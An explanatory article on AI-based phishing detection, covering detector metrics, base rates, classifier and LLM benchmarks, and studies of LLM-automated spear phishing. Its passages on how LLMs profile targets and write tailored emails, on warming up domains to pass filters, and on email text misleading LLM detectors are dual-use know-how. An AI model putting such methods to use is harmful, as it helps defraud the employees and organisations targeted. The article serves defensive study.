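# Using AI to detect and counter phishing and other social engineering

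## What social engineering is and how a detector is judged

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving an attacker money, information or access. It doesn't require a software flaw. An employee who pays a false invoice, or who types a password into a copied login page, uses permissions the employer granted, so the act is hard to tell from ordinary work. Attackers and defenders both now use large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can write and judge messages.

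The best-known form of social engineering is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message while pretending to be a trusted sender. *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an email with a false ChatGPT bill for $23.80. Its link went through a Google address to a copy of OpenAI's login page, built to capture passwords. That email could have gone to anyone, whereas a spear phishing email is written for one recipient, using facts about that person. For example, an email to a payroll clerk might name the clerk's manager and the firm's payroll software. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) mentions a spear phishing campaign against the company's employees.

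Pretexting means inventing a role or situation that makes a request believable. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of phishing from its members and the public, describes an example in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). A gang known as Scripted Sparrow sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching, along with a forged chain of replies between the coaching firm and one of the company's executives. Voice fraud, or "vishing", is deception by telephone. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers who phoned while posing as the IT help desk, a role that gives callers an excuse to ask about passwords and logins. Some callers now clone the voice of a real person. The categories overlap, since the help-desk call is also pretexting, but they give a detector different evidence. A phishing email usually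 contains a link to check, while a phone call may provide only the conversation itself.

### The scale of the problem

APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first. June had 425,808, the highest monthly total since April 2023. APWG counts each distinct phishing website that somebody reported as one attack. Thousands of customised links can lead to the same site, so the figure doesn't measure how many emails were sent or how many people were deceived. APWG describes the quarter as the highest since the third quarter of 2025, but this looks like a mistake, because the summary page of its *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* gives 892,494 attacks for that quarter and 1,130,393 for the one before it. The count is therefore rising again but is still below its level a year earlier.

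The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* statistics, a separate count, show a similar total of 1,028,332 attacks from February to April 2026. More recently, Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) recorded a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter.

Trends in these counts need careful reading because mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG, treating the forwarded copies as harmful. The number of distinct email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in early 2026 and then recovered to 83,951, and part of that swing may come from changes in reporting. In the same publication, member companies reported that voice phishing rose by 20% over the quarter and phishing by text message by 40%. In business email compromise, where the attacker impersonates a colleague or supplier to an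 employee, the average wire transfer requested was $61,732, up 45%, though attackers don't always get what they request. In 2025, victims in the United States reported more than $3 billion in losses from this kind of fraud to the FBI.

### OpenAI's grant program

On 1 June 2023, OpenAI announced a Cybersecurity Grant Program that would give out $1 million in increments of $10,000, as cash or as credit for using its models. The announcement listed 16 project ideas for defenders, most of them about software and networks, such as patching vulnerabilities or sorting through incidents. One idea was, in full, "Detect and mitigate social engineering tactics". OpenAI did not specify which tactics it meant, what a detector should examine or how to judge success.

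An old security maxim holds that the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. OpenAI granted that attackers face fewer constraints, but expected defenders to gain because they have something more valuable, coordination towards a common goal. This argument has some force for mass phishing. Attackers use the same website or wording on many targets, so a report from one target can protect the others. APWG's shared database of phishing addresses depends on this. The argument has less force for spear phishing, because a message written for one person may contain little that anyone else could recognise.

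OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported over 600 applications and highlighted eight projects, none of them about phishing. They included work on software misconfiguration, flaws in code, agents that respond to network intruders, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text an LLM reads. By March 2025 OpenAI had funded 28 projects, so the eight are only a sample. It then named five priority areas for new grants: software patching, model privacy, detection and response, security integration, and the security of AI agents. Social engineering was not listed, although an applicant could probably have argued that a phishing project fit under "detection and response", which concerned attacks by persistent and well-resourced groups.

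In February 2026 the program grew tenfold and narrowed its focus. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) committed $10 million in credits and sought teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients, all of which work on vulnerabilities or software supply chain security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) set out a separate commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, again centred on weaknesses in code and systems.

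According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), users send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. This is zero-shot detection, meaning that someone asks an LLM for a verdict without first training it on labelled phishing. The figure shows demand for scam detection but not how often the answers are right, which takes several measures to judge.

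### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors give each email a score instead of a plain yes or no. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to sort new ones, typically does this, and an LLM can too if the prompt asks for a rating. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every email that scores above it. The mail system then blocks the flagged email, sets it aside or attaches a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate mail. The same detector can therefore look cautious or aggressive depending on its threshold, which doesn't affect how well it tells phishing from other mail.

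Four measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks.
- The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

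Recall is calculated only from attack emails, and the false positive rate only from legitimate ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming emails that are attacks.

Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 99 of the phishing emails but also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged emails are phishing, so precision is about 9% and the F1-score is about 0.17. On a test set that was half phishing, the same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1-score of 0.99.

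| 100,000 emails, recall 99% | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half phishing, false positive rate 1% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 100 phishing, false positive rate 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 0.17 |
| 100 phishing, false positive rate 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% | 0.95 |

Raising precision requires a lower false positive rate. In the last row, cutting that rate to 0.01%, or one legitimate email in 10,000, raises precision to about 91%. Perfect recall would barely help, because catching all 100 attacks with the false positive rate still at 1% leaves precision at 9%. Accuracy, the share of all emails sorted correctly, does not reveal this problem. It is 99% in the first two rows, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on the realistic mail.

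With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When attacks are rare, 1 − b is close to 1 and b is tiny, so f must also be tiny for the first term to matter much. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same theorem to software that looks for intruders in a computer's activity logs. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson worried that the people reading the alarms would learn to ignore them. With no experiments from computer security to support this, Axelsson relied on studies of power stations and factories, where operators lose trust in a device that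 is wrong half the time.

### What happens with realistic mixtures

Measured precision also falls as phishing becomes rarer. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, collected phishing websites and legitimate pages that real users had visited, and built test sets with different shares of phishing. They set each detector to 90% recall and measured its precision. Their best detector, a language model they had trained further on labelled pages, reached 97% precision when 24% of the pages were phishing, 54% when 1% were, and 16% when 0.1% were. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working zero-shot, fell from 94% to 7% over the same range. By the formula above, the best detector's 16% corresponds to wrongly flagging roughly one legitimate page in 200, an error rate that would seem respectable on its own. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in the literature to unrealistically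 high base rates, and they list several well-known detectors whose developers used test sets that were half phishing.

Their data are web pages, but tests on email have the same problem. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4 caught every phishing email in a set where 10% were phishing, with a precision of 68%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 2% in a mail stream with one phishing email per thousand.

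People do even worse by these measures. Participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) recognised 74.7% of phishing emails and wrongly labelled 11.2% of legitimate ones as phishing. At those rates, people sorting the 100,000 emails above would catch about 75 phishing emails and raise over 11,000 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, because people are probably more suspicious when sorting emails for a study than when working at their desks. Still, it suggests that a detector can be far from perfect and more accurate than the people it protects.

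A false positive rate that is low in testing may also rise on real mail. *CyberCane* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and will tolerate 100 false alarms, a rate of 1%. Existing classifiers, with thresholds chosen in advance to meet that limit, would produce roughly 2,000. The classifiers still ranked phishing above legitimate mail well enough that thresholds chosen on the hospital's own kind of mail separated the two. The earlier thresholds failed because the scores had shifted between one collection of mail and the next. In a hospital, a false alarm can delay an appointment reminder or a notice about a prescription.

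Precision can improve somewhat without a better model, because the base rate depends on where the detector sits. In the worked example, 9% of the 1,098 flagged emails are phishing. If a second check with the same recall and false positive rate screened only those emails, it would keep 98 of the 99 attacks and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, and precision would again be about 91%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two models trained on similar mail may well both flag the same unusual but honest invoice, in which case the second adds much less. The gain is more plausible when the second check uses different evidence, such as the age of a web address or a phone call to the supposed sender.

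People disagree about how far to rely on detection. Some think AI detectors can be the main defence, with software removing nearly all attacks before anyone reads them, if developers get false positives low enough. Others think defenders should assume some attacks will get through, because a detector with 99% recall still misses one attack in a hundred and attackers can always send more. They argue that the money is better spent on limiting what a deceived employee can give away. Still others think a system should judge what the sender or caller is requesting, such as a payment to a new account or a login code, rather than whether the text or voice is machine-made.

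## The case for AI detectors that read email

People who want AI detectors to be the main defence argue that LLMs avoid the weakness that made earlier software fail. Older classifiers learned the vocabulary of one collection of emails, so much of what they had learned stopped being useful when attackers changed their wording or a company used the detector on different mail. An LLM has learned from a far wider range of text, so it can recognise a deceptive request in wording it has never seen. Attackers can reword an email as often as they like, but it must still request a password or a payment in some form for the fraud to work, which gives the detector something fairly stable to look for. The detector also works before anyone opens the email, so it doesn't rely on a busy employee noticing a strange address.

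### One email, three detectors

*E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a phishing email to Marco, an invented project coordinator at an invented Italian robotics firm. The sender poses as the firm's head of IT, claims to write on behalf of Marco's manager, and asks Marco to urgently verify his company credentials through a link. The original is in Italian, but suppose it arrives in English.

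A word-weighting detector starts by counting words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives each word t in an email d the weight

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)).

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t appears in email d, N is the number of emails in the training collection, and df(t) is the number of those emails that contain t. In a collection of 10,000 emails, a word that appears in every email gets a weight of zero, while "credentials", if it appears in 100, gets ln 100, or about 4.6. Software packages use slightly different versions of this formula.

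Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned from labelled emails. It adds the results and a constant to get z, then converts z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose "urgent" has a weight of 3.9 and "manager" 3.0, and the coefficients are 0.5 for "credentials", 0.4 for "urgent" and −0.3 for "manager", which is more common in legitimate office mail. With a constant of −2, and ignoring the other words, z is about 0.97 and the email has a 72% chance of being phishing. If the attacker replaces "credentials" and "urgent" with "login details" and "before noon", and the detector has no coefficients for the new words, the probability falls to 5%, although the email is still trying to get Marco's password.

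LLMs make this kind of rewording easy. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared emails by their TF-IDF weights and found that phishing written by an LLM was closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was.

DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT, takes context into account. It splits an email into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each as a list of numbers, and revises those numbers in six layers according to the surrounding tokens. "Verify" therefore gets different numbers in "verify your credentials" than in "verify the motor settings". Developers take a model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on emails labelled as phishing or legitimate. Because of the general training, the model can treat "login details" and "credentials" as similar even if only one of them appeared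 in the labelled emails. It still learns about phishing itself from those examples.

A zero-shot LLM needs no labelled emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, gave the model the sender's address, subject and body and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the email was to be suspicious. They counted scores of 50 or more as phishing. In Marco's email, an LLM could detect the combination of an urgent deadline, an appeal to someone else's authority and a link for entering credentials, however the attacker worded them.

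Recent models seem able to identify what an email requests. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), GPT-5.1 labelled images from phishing emails by theme, requested action and impersonated party, with F1-scores between 0.95 and 0.98 against human labels. Judging whether a request is honest is harder. Marco's real IT department might send nearly the same email, and Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

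### Saving the costlier model for uncertain emails

Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails at $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They estimate that GPT-5 would pay for itself if at least 0.69% of incoming mail were phishing, assuming that few clicks lead to a loss. Their calculation leaves out the time people spend on false alarms. Even a few dollars per thousand emails adds up for a large organisation. Because most mail is easy to sort, some designers let a cheap detector handle it and pass the rest to a more expensive one.

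Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, describe a filter of this type, with DistilBERT as the costlier model. AURA sorts spam from legitimate mail, so its targets include advertising as well as phishing. It first examines the links, using features such as their length and the number of unusual characters. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, turns these features into a probability p that the email is spam. AURA then measures how uncertain that result is by its binary entropy,

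U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

U is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. If U is below 0.5, AURA accepts the result from the links. Otherwise DistilBERT reads up to 256 tokens of the email along with the link score, and AURA averages the two probabilities. Emails without links always go to DistilBERT. The cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to p of about 0.11 or 0.89, so the separate cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.80 that Berjawi and colleagues set on p have no effect.

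If the link in Marco's email gave a p of 0.3, U would be 0.88 and DistilBERT would read the text. A score of 0.9 from DistilBERT would bring the average to 0.6, enough to flag the email. But if the attacker used a respectable-looking address and p fell to 0.05, AURA would deliver the email without reading its text. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it. It seems serious, because the fake ChatGPT bill described earlier sent its victims through a Google address.

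AURA's F1-score was 0.986 on email from the collections it was trained on. On two collections held back from training, it scored 0.950 and 0.944, compared with 0.918 and 0.909 for DistilBERT alone. AURA could skip DistilBERT less often on phishing, where the links looked more ordinary. It sent DistilBERT 77% of the emails in a phishing collection, compared with 45% in a collection of general spam. Scores for attacks from 2025 were lower, at about 0.92 in both collections.

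Those held-out scores may still be too high. The attacks date from 2015 to 2025, but all the legitimate mail in both tests came from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A detector could score well partly by telling old office mail from recent mail.

Cisco has experimented with a similar arrangement, with an LLM as the second reader. Its email security product would send the LLM only emails that other detectors had judged with medium confidence, along with those detectors' intermediate findings. As with AURA, the LLM can't catch an attack that the other detectors have confidently let through.

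### From old collections to new emails

Pajola and colleagues examined 100 papers to find out why published detectors score close to 100% while phishing still reaches inboxes. Most of the papers relied on the same few datasets, which contain mainly English emails from before 2010 and often label ordinary spam as phishing. For example, one email in SpamAssassin, a popular dataset, offers a holiday and a Pentium PC.

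They then trained six classifiers, five using TF-IDF and one using DistilBERT, on each of eight datasets and tested them on all eight. Enron and LingSpam each appear in two versions, so the eight datasets come from six sources. Nearly all the classifiers scored above 0.9 on held-out emails from the dataset they were trained on, and most did much worse on the other datasets. The table gives F1-scores for three classifiers trained on CEAS, a dataset from a 2008 spam-filtering competition. The last row, calculated from the size of each dataset, gives the score for flagging every email.

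| Trained on CEAS | CEAS | Seven other old datasets | New LLM-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.27 to 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.83 | 0.01 to 0.35 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flagging every email | 0.72 | 0.27 to 0.89 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression scored 0.27 on LingSpam, where only about 16% of the emails are labeled as phishing, so flagging every email would have scored about the same. DistilBERT did better on unfamiliar email. Its score fell by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.51 for logistic regression.

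*The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models* (Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan, 2026) identifies a likely cause. The researchers trained TF-IDF models to guess which of six public datasets an email came from, and the logistic regression model was right 97% of the time. Their phishing classifiers relied partly on dates, web domains, headers and other marks of a particular dataset. If the phishing in a dataset comes from different years or mail servers than the legitimate mail, a classifier can score well by learning that difference.

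Training on several datasets at once helps a good deal. When Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan trained logistic regression on five datasets and tested it on the one left out, its F1-score stayed between 0.82 and 0.90. In the equivalent test by Pajola and colleagues, a simple neural network using TF-IDF scored 0.89 to 0.98, though when a version of Enron or LingSpam was left out, the training data still included the other version of the same dataset. DistilBERT was less consistent, falling to 0.46 on SpamAssassin. These results suggest that word weighting can work and that much of its weakness comes from narrow training data.

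Training classifiers on more old emails did not make them reliable on new ones, however. Pajola and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini invent companies and employees, then write phishing and legitimate emails tailored to each person, including the email to Marco. The English part of the collection has 5,996 phishing emails and 5,506 legitimate ones. Classifiers trained on all eight older datasets scored at most 0.75 on it, hardly better than flagging everything. Of 14 LLMs tested zero-shot, 12 scored at least 0.8. The best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 0.95, and the weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 0.7.

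This is good evidence that LLMs handle unfamiliar phishing better than classifiers trained on old mail, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a real inbox. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the emails, both legitimate and phishing, and was also one of the 14 LLMs tested. Its instructions for each phishing email specified whom to impersonate and which persuasion technique to use, and phishing written this way may be easy for another LLM to spot. People did at least find the emails more convincing than the old ones. Thirty participants rated their quality at 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.57 for SpamAssassin's phishing.

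About half of the emails were phishing, which was also unrealistic. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had a precision and recall of 95% each, it would have wrongly flagged about one in 20 legitimate emails, which is far too many when attacks are rare.

Pajola and colleagues also tested two of the LLMs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, on the older datasets. Both scored at least 0.86 on seven of the eight, but only 0.53 and 0.56 on the last, a collection published by Chataut and colleagues in 2024. About 80% of its emails are labelled phishing, so flagging everything would have scored 0.89, and the LLMs must have passed most of the supposed phishing as legitimate. Pajola and colleagues suspect that some labels are wrong. Classifiers trained on this collection scored almost the same on most of the other datasets as flagging everything would, which also suggests bad labels. But nobody has relabelled the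 emails, so the low scores could still reflect a real weakness in the LLMs.

### LLMs as attackers and as detectors

Heiding and colleagues tested LLMs at both writing and detecting phishing emails. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. One group received a generic email adapted from spam, and 12% clicked the link. A second group received an email that human experts had written to offer a research collaboration, and 54% clicked. For the others, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email. The click rate was 54% when the process was fully automated and 56% when a human could correct the results.

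With about 25 people in each group, the study is too small to distinguish 54% from 56%, but the gap between either figure and 12% is large. A click also doesn't always lead to a stolen password. The most telling evidence for better detectors may be that commercial spam filters blocked none of the AI-written emails. The researchers had prepared their sending domains by exchanging harmless messages first, as a careful attacker might.

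Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as detectors on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. LLMs had written 301 of the phishing emails, 51 from the experiment and 250 addressed to invented people. Human experts had written nine, and the other 53 were ordinary phishing emails from archives and an inbox. Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect.

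GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged two of the legitimate ones. Moving its threshold would not have helped much with the hardest phishing emails, which Claude had written to invented people, because their average suspicion score was 24, compared with 22 for legitimate mail. An organisation that chose GPT-4o because it had heard that LLMs can detect phishing would have been badly protected.

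There are also reasons to be cautious about Claude's result. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 18. The 301 LLM-written emails came from the same prompt template, so they are less varied than one would expect of 301 emails. Claude also often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and that clue would be missing if the attacker had taken over a real colleague's account.

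In a smaller test in the third quarter of 2024, Heiding and colleagues gave five LLMs 20 emails. The models caught far more phishing when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked to describe its intention. Claude sorted all 20 correctly when asked about suspicion. Mistral flagged many legitimate emails when asked the same question, so the paper's conclusion that such prompting does not increase false positives can't be true of every model.

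This matters for AI agents that manage an inbox, because their main instructions may have nothing to do with phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that, under the worst instructions, such agents let phishing through more than 97% of the time. The researchers searched for harmful wording, so agents with ordinary instructions should do better. Still, a detection rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a company that changes the prompt can't assume the old rate holds.

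### Changed mixtures and newer models

A detector also has to work when the share of phishing in the mail changes. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan found that classifiers trained on mail with a lot of phishing kept their high recall as long as the threshold stayed fixed. But recall dropped sharply when the researchers limited the number of alerts, as an organisation with few analysts would have to. Classifiers trained on mail with little phishing flagged too few emails when attacks were common, and missed many of the attacks.

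A zero-shot LLM has no labelled training mail to skew it in this way. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026), Grok-3-Beta, given labelled examples in its prompt, reached an F1-score of 0.906 on a set of links that was 10% phishing. That is encouraging, though a link gives a model much less to interpret than an email does.

LLMs can also be inconsistent when they classify emails. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same 2,000 human-written emails in six runs, with the same prompts. ChatGPT processed all of them, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot processed fewer, but was accurate and reliable on those. Gemini often returned partial or malformed answers. An organisation could reduce the inconsistency by running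 a model several times and taking the majority verdict, but this would cost several times as much. People who ask a chatbot only once about a worrying email don't have this safeguard, and ChatGPT users send millions of these questions a month.

Most of the results so far come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models might well do better, but the published tests of them are few and hard to interpret. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 4 Maverick and Jev 1.13, a model built to return decisions instead of text. The models were given the sender, the subject and a few facts such as length and number of spelling errors, but not the body of the email. On a set that was about half phishing, recall was between 92% and 98%, but precision was only 65% to 71%. Jev, the most accurate, wrongly flagged about 38% of the legitimate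 emails. Because the input was so limited, the test measures how well the models classify email from little information more than how well they read it.

Abnormal AI, a company that sells email security software, reports much lower recall for LLMs. It compared its own product with seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each of which judged every email once. The best caught 54% of confirmed attacks and the weakest under 5%. They took roughly 8 to 32 seconds to return a verdict. Abnormal AI has an obvious interest in this result. Even so, Heiding and colleagues measured 97.25% with an older model, which suggests that the choice of test emails can matter more than the age of the model.

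## The case for assuming that some phishing gets through

Attackers once had to research each spear phishing target by hand, so most people received only generic phishing. LLMs can now do the research and write the email for a few cents, and email filters often miss the result. People who expect some phishing to get through would therefore rather limit the damage one mistake can do than try to catch the last few emails that filters miss.

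A simple calculation shows how much a few missed emails matter. If an attacker sends n emails, the detector has recall r, and each person who receives a missed email clicks with probability c, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − (1 − r) × c)^n.

If an organization is sent 1,000 phishing emails and people click on 10% of those that reach them, a detector that catches 97% leaves a 95% chance that somebody clicks. Catching 99% lowers the chance to 63%, and catching 99.9% lowers it to about 10%. These figures assume that each email is caught or missed independently, which is somewhat pessimistic, because a mail system that catches one email can often find others like it.

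### A test on 7,700 university employees

The 10% click rate comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. Their program searched the web for each employee's email address and kept the first five results. Small LLMs running on the researchers' own hardware then extracted facts about the person, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list of 12 and wrote an email containing a link. Typical subjects were conference invitations and research collaborations.

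For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 spear phishing emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received a generic email, either a password-reset notice adapted from an earlier exercise or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, handwritten | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
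| Spear phishing, LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, handwritten | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The program took about 45 seconds per email and cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each. At a click rate of 10%, an attacker would pay roughly $0.30 per click.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, LLM personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among employees with public information online, a large effect for three cents. The paper concludes that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that compares different groups of people. The researchers could personalise emails only for the 4,010 employees with public information, and most of the generic emails went to everyone else. As a check, they also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 led to a click, or 5.9%.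 The equivalent rate for LLM spear phishing is 10.4%. The paper's table gives 10.0% because it divides clicks by emails sent instead of emails delivered.

Personalisation barely raised the click rate among employees with the longest profiles. They clicked on 6.3% of the LLM spear phishing emails and 5.5% of the generic ones, while employees with shorter profiles clicked on about 12% of the spear phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the LLM paraphrased long profiles and lost the specific details that make an email convincing. However, the typical share of profile words that appeared in the email was 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the others, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate. People with many public web pages may instead click less because they are more used to unsolicited invitations.

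In other ways the study probably understates the danger. The university had warned employees a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, and the study's LLMs were much weaker than the best commercial ones. The handwritten emails did 2.4 times as well as the automated ones, whereas in the smaller experiment by Heiding and colleagues, a tool using Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human experts. Only 99 handwritten emails were delivered, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%.

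The two generic emails in Braunschweig did about equally well, so fluent writing alone gave attackers no advantage. The extra clicks seem to have come mainly from the personal facts. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result from another large organisation, where LLM-written and human-written emails performed about the same overall, although the LLM did better in one of three scenarios, an email about something timely.

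### What the university's filter missed

The university exempted the sending server from its spam filter during the experiment, so the click rates measure how people respond to emails that reach them. In a separate result, Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

Czybik and colleagues don't describe how they set up the filter test or whether the filter used an LLM. The links in the experiment led to a harmless training page. If the test used the same links, a filter that checks where links lead would have found nothing to block. The result is therefore evidence about one commercial product and doesn't show whether an LLM detector would have done better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught every LLM-written email when Heiding and colleagues tested it.

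*PiMRef* (2025) offers somewhat broader evidence. In its tests, LLMs inferred people's interests from their profiles and wrote emails to match, and the emails got past nearly all the commercial and academic detectors tested. The paper proposes a detector that checks an email against reference knowledge instead of looking for suspicious patterns in the wording.

LLM detectors have weaknesses of their own. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* found that text inside an email can mislead the LLM that reads it. Performance can also vary by language. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English but 30.6% in Bangla, which would be too high to be practical for a Bangla-speaking office.

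Czybik and colleagues concede that detection becomes feasible once patterns emerge across a campaign. Their 3,310 personalised emails came from only 12 invented senders, an average of about 276 emails each, and they say a filter could have used the sender names as a reliable signal. One alert employee who reported an email could have protected hundreds of colleagues. Attackers can easily invent more senders, but they also need web domains that mail systems trust, which take time and money to prepare. Campaign detection is also less help to the first few recipients, who may click before anyone has reported an email.

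### How much phishing do LLMs write?

Estimates of the share of phishing that uses LLMs range from a few percent to more than 80%, so defenders may not have time to prepare. *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026), by Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to report suspicious emails, found that AI-generated emails made up 1% to 4% of reported threats for most of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026), by KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, gives a figure of 85.8% for a recent six-month period.

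Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a more careful measurement, made by researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago with the email security company. They ran software that recognises LLM-written text on malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the researchers could measure the software's false positive rate from how many of those it flagged. For example, if such software flagged 1% of the older emails and 15% of the newer ones, false positives alone could not explain the increase.

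By April 2025, LLMs had written about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages. The 14% figure is more relevant to phishing, since much spam is only unwanted advertising. That figure is now well over a year old, and the share was rising. It also covers only emails that Barracuda caught, so the share among emails that escaped detection could be quite different.

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. Barracuda's figures are for text that an LLM wrote, while KnowBe4 counts attacks that use AI "in some form", which could include an automatically generated link or attachment. KnowBe4 reported in 2025 that 82.6% of phishing emails showed "some use of AI", but *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on LLM-written phishing, restated this as 82% of phishing emails incorporating LLMs.

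Hoxhunt counts emails that passed a filter and that an employee then reported, so its figures depend on what filters miss and what employees notice. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) lists the signs Hoxhunt used, including descriptive comments left in an email's code, emojis that emphasise an action, and overly polished language. A careful attacker can remove the comments and emojis, and some people write formally without help. The December jump may also reflect a few large campaigns, because the most common theme was free products and rewards.

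There is less evidence of the easy personalisation that worries Czybik and colleagues. Hoxhunt did not see mass automated spear phishing, and many AI-generated emails still contained unfilled placeholders for the victim's details. Barracuda found that LLM-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than others, but were no more urgent. Attackers seemed to be using LLMs to improve their English and produce variations of an email, without changing their tactics.

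*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing from APWG's collection with emails that LLMs had written using people's social media posts. Only 8.6% of the real spear phishing emails counted as personalised, compared with 75% to 92% of the LLM-written ones. The 8.6% figure is oddly low, because the researchers had already defined spear phishing as targeted and personalised. Their LLM judges may have applied a stricter standard when rating personalisation than when identifying spear phishing. Still, most attackers had apparently not yet adopted the level of personalisation that the experiments show is possible. This could change quickly, since the LLM-written emails cost three cents each.

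### Checking the page behind the link

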